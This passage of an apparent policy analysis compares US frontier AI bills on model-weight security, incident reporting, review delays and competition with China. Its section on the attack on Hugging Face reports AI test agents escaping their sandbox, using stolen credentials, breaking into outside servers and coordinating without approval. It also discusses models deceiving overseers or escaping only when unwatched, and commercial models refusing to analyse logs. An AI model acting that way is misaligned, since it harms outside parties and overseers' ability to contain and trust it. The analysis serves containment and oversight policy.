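| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion, several years | Fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 2 and 3 and again between levels 4 and 5, so a company at level 4 is still far from safe against a government determined to steal its model. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet meet level 5 and that reaching it would take years, probably with help from national security agencies.

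Developers' statements suggest they have been aiming for the middle of this scale. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new protections were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly level 3, minus protection against the most skilled insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could help with weapons and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario published in April 2025, assumed that a leading American developer would still be at level 2 in early 2026 and working toward level 3.

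None of this proves what the companies have achieved. They have good reasons not to publish details of their defenses, and a security target in a policy document doesn't itself prevent theft. An independent attempt to steal a decoy file would be much better evidence than a company's description of its controls, and CISA could have made such tests part of the standard.

### Moving up a level

Suppose Alder Labs is at level 2. It encrypts its weights and has decent laptops and firewalls, but it keeps 12 copies of its best model on various servers, and 300 researchers can download the model. One dishonest researcher could walk out with it on a small drive.

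To reach level 3, Alder would first have to find all the copies and delete most of them. It would then cut the number of people with access to the file from 300 to perhaps 20 and require two of them to approve any transfer. The other researchers would use the model through an interface that lets them run it but not export it. Alder would also need to vet and monitor the 20, and pay outsiders to try to steal the weights.

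A crime syndicate would find this much harder, and most of the equipment is ordinary. The main drawback is the inconvenience to researchers who study a model's internal workings. They need direct access to its weights, and would have to wait for approval or work in a special environment. A company in a hurry will be tempted to grant exceptions, and in a year the access list could be back to 100.

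Getting to level 4 takes more than extra guards, because a state can find flaws in commercial software that nobody else knows about. Alder has to assume that an intruder will sometimes get in, and make it hard to get the weights out. One useful control is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the servers, which works because weights are far larger than text.

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. An intruder could copy it in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take more than 11 days, giving Alder a fair chance to notice. That limit would still allow about 250,000 tokens a second, enough to serve 5,000 people each reading 50 tokens a second.

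A popular service needs far more capacity than that, so Alder would have to raise the limit or spread users over many separate groups of servers. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in about three days. The limit also doesn't protect other secrets, such as a training method that might fit in a two-page email. Section 7 of S. 5616 covers that kind of "sensitive information" too.

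CISA should probably have set level 3 as the minimum for every developer that holds the weights of a covered model, and level 4 for models that fail the office's tests for CBRN or cyber risks. Requiring level 5 by a fixed date would be unrealistic, since companies would have to break the law or stop work. The NSA could help them more by sharing what it knows about foreign hackers.

Any copy of the weights that the NSA receives for government review gives thieves another target. Officials could reduce this risk by testing models on the developer's servers where possible.

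### Chip buyers, cloud customers and data centers

The customer checks in S. 5616 were meant to help officials notice if a foreign government tried to train its own model instead of stealing one. The review office would write know-your-customer standards, like those banks follow, for chip sellers and cloud companies. A supplier would have to record a foreign customer's name, the place where it would use the product, its internet address if relevant, and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own it.

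A foreign company could avoid the check by setting up an American subsidiary. The bill's definition of a United States person includes any entity organized under American law and any person in the country. A Delaware shell company would qualify whoever owned it, and the supplier would not have to ask about the owner. Congress should have based the check on the owner's nationality.

Legitimate customers would face a lot of paperwork because the rule for cloud companies has no minimum purchase. A French student renting a $5 server would have to answer the same questions as a company renting 10,000 chips. A threshold based on computing power would have exempted nearly all ordinary customers. The Commerce Department had proposed a similar check on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, so cloud companies knew roughly what to expect.

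Collecting the information doesn't ensure that officials will use it. In their November roundup, Lau and colleagues describe Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Commerce agents investigated it for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce didn't add the company to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Better customer records might have shortened the investigation, but officials were already suspicious.

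Owners of data centers that reach 10^20 operations a second would have to report only the location and the owner's name. An Nvidia H100, a chip that developers used widely in 2024, can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is about 100,000 of them. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the same chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 would be enough. The bill doesn't specify the precision, but it refers to the theoretical maximum speed, so the lower count is probably right.

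Owners wouldn't have had to report who was using the chips or what for. The bill also counted only machines in the same place, so a company could have split a training run between two sites of 6×10^19 operations each and reported neither. The register would have shown where frontier training could happen, which might have helped CISA decide which sites to focus on, but not whether anyone was training a dangerous model.

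### Security rules in the defense bills

Members of Congress often attach proposals that could not pass alone to the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework is to address theft, tampering and insider threats, and to prioritize the most capable systems. It applies to companies through their defense contracts, so it does not bind developers that don't sell to the Pentagon. It could still raise security more widely, because a company that secures its model weights for military customers is unlikely to protect the same weights less well elsewhere.

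The 2027 act was still under negotiation at the end of November. According to Lau and colleagues, members of both parties wanted to add chip export controls, and both parties' House leaders supported the idea. One candidate was the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. That would be harder to evade than the customer checks in S. 5616, because giving a false address doesn't change a chip's location. Another was the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose revised version would ban both selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese customers remote access to them. The Commerce Department had addressed part of the remote access problem on 16 November with an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad.

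These measures would make it harder for a rival to train its own model, but they wouldn't require Alder to secure the model it already has.

### Weight security in a published plan

The FRONTIER Act leaves the choice of security controls mostly to developers. The July House text requires a large developer to explain in its published risk framework how it secures nonpublic weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". Including modification is sensible because a saboteur could alter the weights to plant a hidden behavior without taking anything.

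The Under Secretary's minimum requirements must address weight security, so they could set a RAND security level or something similar. The bill gives CISA and the NSA no role in writing the requirements, although those agencies know far more about foreign hackers than a new office in Commerce would. It also protects only weights, not the other secrets that S. 5616 covered.

A frontier developer below the large tier would have to report the theft of its weights but would have no duty to secure them. This is hard to justify, because a model stolen from a start-up is as dangerous as one stolen from a large company. A small company may not be able to afford level 4 security, but it could keep fewer copies of its weights and give fewer people access to them.

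Auditors create another risk, since a spy could recruit any outsider who can see a developer's systems. The bill lets developers restrict what compliance auditors copy and require them to work on the premises. IVOs get wider access, and the restrictions on them must be "narrowly tailored". That seems a fair balance as long as the Under Secretary requires IVOs to meet security standards themselves.

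### Reports within 72 hours

S. 5616 doesn't expressly require a developer to report the theft of its model weights. The developer would report on whether it had followed CISA's standards, so it could in theory report full compliance shortly after its best model was stolen. CISA might have included a duty to report thefts in those standards, but the FRONTIER Act expressly includes one.

The Act defines four critical safety incidents:

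- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Weight theft and loss of control count as incidents even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's frontier law counts them only when they lead to death or injury, which is too late for a warning to be much use. The deception rule applies only when the deception raises the risk. A model that lied about finishing a coding task would not trigger it, and the developer would be the first to judge whether a more serious lie did.

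Every frontier developer, of any size, would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. Suppose a thief copies Alder's weights on 1 March, an engineer notices strange traffic on 20 March, and Alder confirms the theft on 25 March. The report is probably due on 28 March, although an official might argue that the strange traffic was enough to start the 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

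The June draft gave developers 15 days to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft applied to large developers, which would have reported to CAISI. Under the 15-day rule, Alder would have had until 9 April. The Act's three-day deadline is better for theft, because officials who hear sooner may be able to catch the thief or warn other companies that use the same faulty software. Engineers don't always understand an attack after three days, but the Act lets them amend the report later.

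The first report need only include the date, some information about the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Any further requirements depend on regulations that the Under Secretary may or may not write. *Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the bill gives the office no power to issue subpoenas or otherwise investigate, so officials would largely depend on what a small developer with no IVO chose to tell them.

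The same article suggests a permanent investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines plane crashes. Its best evidence is the Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022. That board produced a serious study of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, but it had no subpoena power or statutory basis, and the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025 during an investigation. According to Lau and colleagues, the new House AI caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body after AI incidents. Its members will rely on their contacts in industry and government, which cannot replace investigators with the power to demand logs.

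Employees may know about an incident before their managers want to report it. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for incidents accepts reports from any "member of the public", so the advocacy group ARI is not quite right to object, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the Act gives whistleblowers no avenue to report violations. However, the July text does not stop a developer from firing an engineer who uses the channel. The June draft had protections against this, and the sponsors should restore them. They should also require the Under Secretary to review these reports, because the Act makes review optional.

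### Near misses

If Alder's model found a flaw in its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but a firewall blocked it, Alder would probably owe no report because nobody had lost control of the model. The same model might later succeed at a company with a weaker firewall.

Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting, according to a Politico account that Lau and colleagues cite. Without the bill text, it isn't clear how far the expansion would go or whether it would include near misses like this one. It should include them, but without requiring a report of every blocked attempt within 72 hours. Modern models constantly try odd things during tests, and an office that received all those reports would soon stop reading them. Developers could instead send a summary of near misses every three months, along with the reports they would already owe on internal use, and report immediately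 only when a model got past every safeguard but the last.

A duty to report escapes could also mislead developers, because a drop in reports would look like progress whatever the cause. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that a company can reduce its reports either by training a model not to escape or by accidentally training it to escape only when nobody is watching. Each report should therefore include how the developer noticed the problem, so that officials can tell whether its monitoring works or whether it found the problem by chance.

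### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* gives an early account based on OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn real software flaws into working attacks. The company had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests, a common practice in such testing.

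The sandbox's only route to the outside was an internal service that fetched software libraries from public sites. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face probably held the test's solutions, then used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to get into its production servers.

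The Common Dreams opinion article *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* summarizes a later investigation by the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research. The investigation found that hundreds of agents had shared discoveries and divided up the work without human approval, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task. METR also revised the early explanation that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how its scoring worked.

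OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and disclosed this publicly the next day.

S. 5616 would have had almost no effect in this case. Nobody is known to have stolen OpenAI's weights, so the security standards would not have applied to the attack itself. The review office's red-teaming standards might have included rules for sandboxes, but the bill did not cover the unreleased model. It also would not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

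Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control by 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the Act as covering any model that breaks out of its sandbox. That is the natural reading, but the Act doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue that it never lost control of a model it could switch off at any moment. The sponsors should define the term to include any unauthorized access to a computer outside the test.

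The deadline would have changed little, since OpenAI disclosed the attack a day after discovering its role. The worse delay was the week it took OpenAI to discover this. A reporting deadline can't help with an incident nobody has noticed, so developers also need a duty to monitor their tests closely enough to notice incidents.

| Proposal | Protection of weights | Incident report | The Hugging Face attack |
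|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Standards from CISA | None required expressly | Probably no duty |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer's published framework, with federal minimums | 72 hours | Probably a report, as loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | 15 days | Probably no duty |

According to AI Central, the Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve a model's weights and records of its activity for investigators, a useful rule that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Companies would also have 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast. However, because the Kill Switch Act has gaps for unreleased models and structured tests, OpenAI might well have been exempt from both duties.

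None of these bills would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and Congress would receive only anonymous annual totals, starting in 2028. Hugging Face had to investigate the attack without knowing that an AI company had the rest of the evidence. AI Central reports that commercial models refused on safety grounds to analyze Hugging Face's logs, so its staff used open-weight models. Ian Reynolds, who manages AI policy at Hugging Face, has since called for standardized disclosure. The FRONTIER Act should require developers to notify the victim and the government at the same time.

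Congress has also started to ask its own questions. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation. Because committees can issue subpoenas, an investigation could obtain documents that the Under Secretary would have no power to demand. However, committees investigate only when a chairman is interested.

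### Writing containment into law

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, told an audience at CSIS in August that the bill rests on the assumption that developers will contain their models, and that he hoped to add "explicit containment prescription guidelines", according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He had also signed a letter on 10 August asking OpenAI for more information, and was still looking for advice on how to turn voluntary practices into law. He has a point about the gap, since the July text covers how developers assess risks and respond to incidents but doesn't require them to keep a dangerous model off the internet while they test it.

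Such a rule could include ordinary precautions that OpenAI could have taken against the attack. OpenAI could have copied the software libraries onto an offline server before the test, so that the sandbox needed no outside connection. It could have run the test on separate machines that held no credentials for other systems. An automatic alarm could have stopped every agent as soon as one contacted an unknown address. Some of these precautions also protect weights, since isolating a network makes it harder for a thief to get in as well as for a model to get out.

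The Common Dreams article proposes matching safeguards to an agent's authority, with stricter rules for an agent that can run code or spend money than for one that summarizes memos. This works well for products, because officials can easily check what permissions a company has granted. It works less well for tests like OpenAI's, in which agents that had no permission to use the internet reached it by finding a previously unknown flaw. Rules for testing should depend on what a model might be able to do, especially when its developer has turned off some of its safeguards.

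Congress could require developers to isolate any test of a model with serious hacking ability, detect an escape within a fixed time, such as an hour, and be able to stop every copy of the model at once. The statute shouldn't list individual precautions, because some tests need a live internet connection and the next model may escape by a route that no list anticipated. The Under Secretary and CISA could update the details. An outside team should test these safeguards by trying to break out before the model does. The same rules should apply to government testers, because AISI's agents took unauthorized action against outsiders during a routine evaluation.

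## Delay and competition with China

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of the first version of his executive order on frontier AI. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the review window from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had opposed the 90-day version and backed the 30-day one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

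Spelled out, the argument against review has four premises:

1. Government review delays the release of American models.
2. The delay costs American developers their lead.
3. Chinese developers face no equal delay.
4. Losing the lead harms national security more than review protects it.

The argument needs all four, and it works much better against a 90-day review than against a 30-day one.

### How much time a review adds

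A 90-day review delays a model's release by the full 90 days only if the developer is otherwise ready to release it when the review starts. Suppose a developer needs 40 days after training to test its model and build safeguards. If the review starts when training ends, a 30-day review adds no delay, a 45-day review adds five days, and a 90-day review adds 50. If the review starts only after the developer has finished this work, the release is delayed by the full length of the review.

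S. 5616 would have made Alder wait for the results of its own tests before giving notice, because the notice had to include them. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could probably hand over its model early and let the NSA test it alongside the developer's own testers. Officials need to see the final version mainly to check the safeguards, so they could measure dangerous abilities on an earlier version and keep the last week or two for that check.

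*Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the developers most likely to volunteer for review already run their own safety evaluations, so testing during the government's review window would largely repeat that work. But a second evaluation can still be useful, as AISI showed when it found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5. If the government's tests largely overlap with the developer's, the two can run at the same time.

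Developers also choose to hold models back. Anthropic shared Mythos only through Project Glasswing, a program whose members it screens. On 2 June, about eight weeks after announcing the model, the company was still adding members, roughly 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The restriction had by then lasted longer than a 45-day review. This is only one case, from a company that talks about safety more than most, and Anthropic could still serve chosen customers and lift the restriction at any time. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also notes that leading developers of closed models don't always release their most capable ones, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

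### Who overtakes a delayed model

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model leads it. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models have led since, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and only two led for more than 90 days. If a company with a leading model had to wait 90 days to release it while its rivals didn't, a rival would probably beat that model before its release. With a 45-day wait, the chances of that would be roughly even.

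The delay would seriously hurt the company, but its rivals are American. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023. If all of them wait 90 days, they release their models in the same order. Officials could still do real damage by reviewing one company more slowly than another, which is a good reason for fixed deadlines.

How much a delay matters for competition with China depends on how far behind the Chinese models are. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, based on data through December 2025. Its later scores suggest a similar gap. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored just below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier.

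The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were closer, trailing by an average of four months between January and May 2026. That estimate counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

| Review | As a share of a seven-week lead | What remains of a seven-month gap | What remains of a four-month gap |
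|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 45 days | 92% | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 90 days | 184% | 4 months | 1 month |

The table assumes that the review adds its full length to the wait and that Chinese release dates don't change. Even so, American models would come out first, except for a model that officials refuse because they judge it too dangerous to release. Under S. 5616, a refusal and a successful second attempt could take 225 days, slightly longer than the average gap.

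A gap of several months is the better-supported estimate, but not everyone accepts it. State of AI, an annual report on the industry, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which concluded that the performance gap between the two countries has effectively closed. If that is right, even a short review could put a Chinese model ahead. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), DeepSeek's own technical paper put its V4 model three to six months behind. CFR adds that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to build their next models. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

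The delay also doesn't grow with each model. If every model comes out 90 days late, the fifth is 90 days late too, as long as the developer keeps working during the reviews, which S. 5616 would have allowed. The delay would accumulate if lost sales left the developer with less money for chips, or if a law also restricted internal use. Dario Amodei has proposed a wait before a powerful model is used to develop its successor. That would slow American research itself, so the argument about competition with China applies to it much more strongly than to a review before release.

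Some of the Chinese progress may depend on American releases. A US official told Reuters that distillation (training on another model's outputs) is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. If so, delaying an American release would also delay the Chinese models trained on its outputs, and the gap would shrink by less than the length of the review. A politician would then find it hard to argue both that China merely copies American models and that China will pull ahead while those models are under review. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the official's claim and gave as much credit to engineering, algorithms and data. If they are right, a review would shrink the gap more.

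### What Chinese developers have to do

Chinese developers face government checks, which caused long delays in 2023. Companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. He says the approvals were essentially licenses at first but are now more like registration. Companies still have to run and submit many tests, but most of that work concerns political content and social issues.

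It is unclear how strict China's registration process is. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 and found that the procedures were poorly formalized and constantly changing. Regulators could turn registration into something like licensing by not accepting a company's filing until they were satisfied with the model.

China has since added rules on the dangers that worry Washington. A May 2026 policy requires developers to get better at detecting and stopping misbehaving AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and officials are drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

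In October, China also proposed export controls on the weights of some very large or highly ranked models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that since 16 October companies have had to register such exports in advance, although the rules are not yet final. The controls would slow some sales abroad but not releases inside China.

China may add more checks. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) argues that Beijing loosens control over AI when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, the delays facing US and Chinese developers would become more equal as Chinese models catch up, although the evidence for this pattern covers less than a decade of policy.

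The claim that Chinese developers face no equal delay is about half right for now. They face substantial paperwork, but there is no sign that each new model is routinely delayed 90 days for a security review. The most abrupt interruption so far, the June directive against Anthropic, happened in the United States.

### What the lead is worth

The government could keep its own advantage during a review, because its experts would see the model before any other government did. But companies that defend hospitals and power stations would normally have to wait for the release, while attackers already have useful tools. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

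Keeping the best American models from defenders for three months could do real harm. Congress could avoid most of that harm by letting vetted defenders use a model during the review. S. 5616 would have made this difficult because it treated such early access as deployment.

The rest of the lead is mostly commercial. It matters for security over time because sales pay for chips and research, but finding out that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent is well worth losing a month of sales. Three months of lost sales is a large loss if the model turns out to be harmless. On these numbers, a 30-day review that runs alongside the developer's own tests is therefore easy to defend, but a 90-day wait that starts after those tests is not.

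### How security could protect the lead

Supporters of federal rules have a competitive argument of their own:

- A rival that steals a model's weights gets the result without paying for the training.
- If somebody uses an American model in a serious attack, the government will respond with harsher rules.
- Trusted testing makes governments and businesses more willing to buy American models.

Each of these is a separate reason, so the case can survive if one of them turns out to be wrong.

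The point about theft is the strongest in principle. If a Chinese company stole the weights of the best American model, it would immediately close its seven-month gap. Security measures that delayed a release by a month would be worth it if they reduced the chance of such a theft by more than about 14 percentage points (one month in seven). Most measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, wouldn't delay the release. This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of security, because American developers would soon have a newer model and the thief would have to steal again or learn from what it took.

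There appears to be no confirmed public case of a foreign rival stealing the weights of a leading American model. In the best-documented espionage case, a federal jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He copied more than a thousand confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centers. They would have helped a rival train its own model, but they didn't contain a model. A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

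### Evidence of copying

Large-scale copying of outputs is much better documented than theft. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

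These accounts come from the researchers themselves, so there is little doubt that the copying took place. It is less clear whether it was wrong, because distillation isn't illegal in itself and developers elsewhere use it too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models.

The claims of covert copying on an industrial scale are still mostly unproven. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reports that in the same week Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for Commerce Secretary, told senators that DeepSeek appeared to have misappropriated American technology. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Anthropic has since accused Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation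 illegal. The US government made a similar public accusation against Chinese companies in September 2026. Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its claims deserve some weight, but it also competes with the companies it accuses.

Chinese officials replied in July that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming seems to share some of the American concern, though for a different reason. He banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying could at best keep narrowing the gap with competitors and would make it hard to overtake them.

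The security duties in S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would do almost nothing to prevent distillation, because a developer can secure its weights perfectly and still sell a rival the answers it needs to train its own model. Monitoring would help against a company that sends millions of questions through false accounts, but requests for 5,000 answers would be easy to miss among a busy customer's ordinary traffic. Supporters of the bills therefore shouldn't cite distillation as a reason to require weight security. The better argument is that stolen weights would give a rival all of the model's abilities, while distillation preserves only selected skills.

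### Harsher rules and customer trust

Events in 2026 support the claim that dangerous incidents lead to harsher rules. Mythos alarmed an administration that had promised to leave the industry alone. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists rogue behavior by advanced models among the reasons the administration changed course. The AI Kill Switch Act followed the attack on Hugging Face. Rules written in a hurry tend to be crude, as the June directive was.

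This gives the industry as a whole a reason to be careful, but it gives each company a weaker one. If Alder saves $50 million by skimping on security and causes a disaster, every developer suffers from the law passed in response. A legal minimum would stop Alder from gaining at its competitors' expense.

There is less evidence that testing helps sales. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the government when the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let its model be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Private customers may care more about price and openness. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July attack. A hospital or bank might well pay more for a model that an independent body had tested, but nobody seems to have measured this.

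### Foreign models in the American market

A mandatory review could also apply to Chinese models sold in the United States, as the one in S. 5616 would have, which would make delays in the US market more equal for American and Chinese developers. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open-source models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, so it leaves out most of the leading Chinese models.

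Suppose Alibaba wanted to sell American customers access to a new model with more than two trillion parameters. The American AI Security Act would require it to give the NSA access first. It might also need Beijing's permission to send the weights abroad under China's draft export rules (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). Alibaba might stay out of the American market, leaving Alder with one fewer competitor at home.

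A review can't delay a model whose weights are already online. Americans could download it on the first day while Alder's model waited for the NSA, which is the fairest complaint about delay. CAISI can at least test such models quickly and publish warnings. It found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That gap may not last, since one American think tank expects a Chinese model as capable as Mythos by February 2027.

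Congress could also restrict which models the government buys and uses. The China FIREWALL Act, which Josh Gottheimer introduced on 1 October with Republican Nick LaLota, would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk. The ban would apply regardless of how safe a particular model was, so it would serve more to protect American sales than to screen models for danger.

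### Where the politicians stand

Gottheimer sees no conflict between competing with China and reviewing American models. On 17 November he said that officials must look at powerful models before deployment and that voluntary testing can't replace national security oversight. His bill partly addresses concerns about delay by letting a developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

Josh Hawley welcomed Trump's order on 2 June but said he "would go farther" and make reporting and monitoring mandatory through his bill with Richard Blumenthal. That bill has no deadline for testing, so it is more open to the objection about delay than Gottheimer's bill is.

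Ted Cruz, whose objection stopped the AI Safety Board bill on 29 September, has long argued that light regulation is how America will beat China. His own SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. One senator's objection doesn't show how the Senate would have voted.

Trump's position has changed less than his June order might suggest. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that he has encouraged "self-policing" by the companies and still bristles at anything that could hinder the industry.

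Romney's group tried to satisfy both sides. S. 5616 included a sense of Congress, a formal statement of opinion with no legal force, that American industry must keep its advantage in AI. The bill's test for prohibiting a model didn't mention that advantage. Shorter deadlines and early access for vetted defenders would have done more to protect the American lead.

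## Compliance costs, new entrants and state laws

Besides delaying models, federal rules would cost developers money. No one appears to have published an estimate of what testing, audits, reporting and security would cost one frontier developer. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost only after a full committee approves it, and no full committee approved S. 5616 or the FRONTIER Act.

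Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the tech trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, Broadband Breakfast reports. This is the largest figure in the debate, but more than nine-tenths of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which were enacted in 2025 alone, so it doesn't show what a safety audit would cost.

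### A rough budget for one developer

Running the tests probably costs less than hiring the experts they require. AISI let Mythos use 100 million tokens for each attack on a simulated network, so ten attempts could use a billion tokens, which would cost $10,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a government testing center would spend more on scarce experts and classified computers than on computing power. Developers need the same experts but not the classified computers.

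Suppose Alder Labs spends $20 million a year complying with the FRONTIER Act. It pays 25 people an average of $600,000 each to test its models and write the documents the Act requires, and spends another $5 million on its compliance auditor and computing. The smallest developer in the bill's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so $20 million would be 6% of its AI spending. The smallest developer in the top tier spends ten times as much, so the share would be 0.6%, although it would also have to pay an IVO.

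These figures are invented, and they probably overstate the costs the law would add, because the leading developers already publish safety frameworks and test their models. CSIS found that most of the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice. Security costs are harder to estimate. Deleting spare copies of the weights costs almost nothing, but a network that can resist a foreign intelligence service could be very expensive. A sensible developer would buy some of that protection even if the law didn't require it.

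Compliance also carries non-financial risks. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this concern by letting developers restrict what compliance auditors copy, but an auditor who later works for a competitor will still remember what they saw.

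### Fines for large and small companies

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.9% of revenue for a company with $40 billion in annual revenue. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine rather than comply. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would owe more than a full year's revenue within 11 days. Courts could order much less than the maximum, but a small company's lawyers have to consider the worst case.

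The policy framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would scale penalties with a developer's global revenue. If the maximum penalty were 0.01% of annual revenue per day, the larger company would face up to $4 million a day and the start-up up to $1,000. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would pay nothing, so Congress should use revenue or AI spending, whichever is higher. If that laboratory spent $1 billion a year on AI, it would then face up to $100,000 a day.

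FPF suggests that the federal draft's penalties may be less stringent than state penalties, which aren't clearly limited to $1 million a day for a continuing violation. That could be true for a company that breaks several rules at once. But if Alder filed one report 100 days late, the federal maximum would be $100 million, while California's would be $1 million if a court counted the late report as a single violation.

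### Do the rules keep out new companies?

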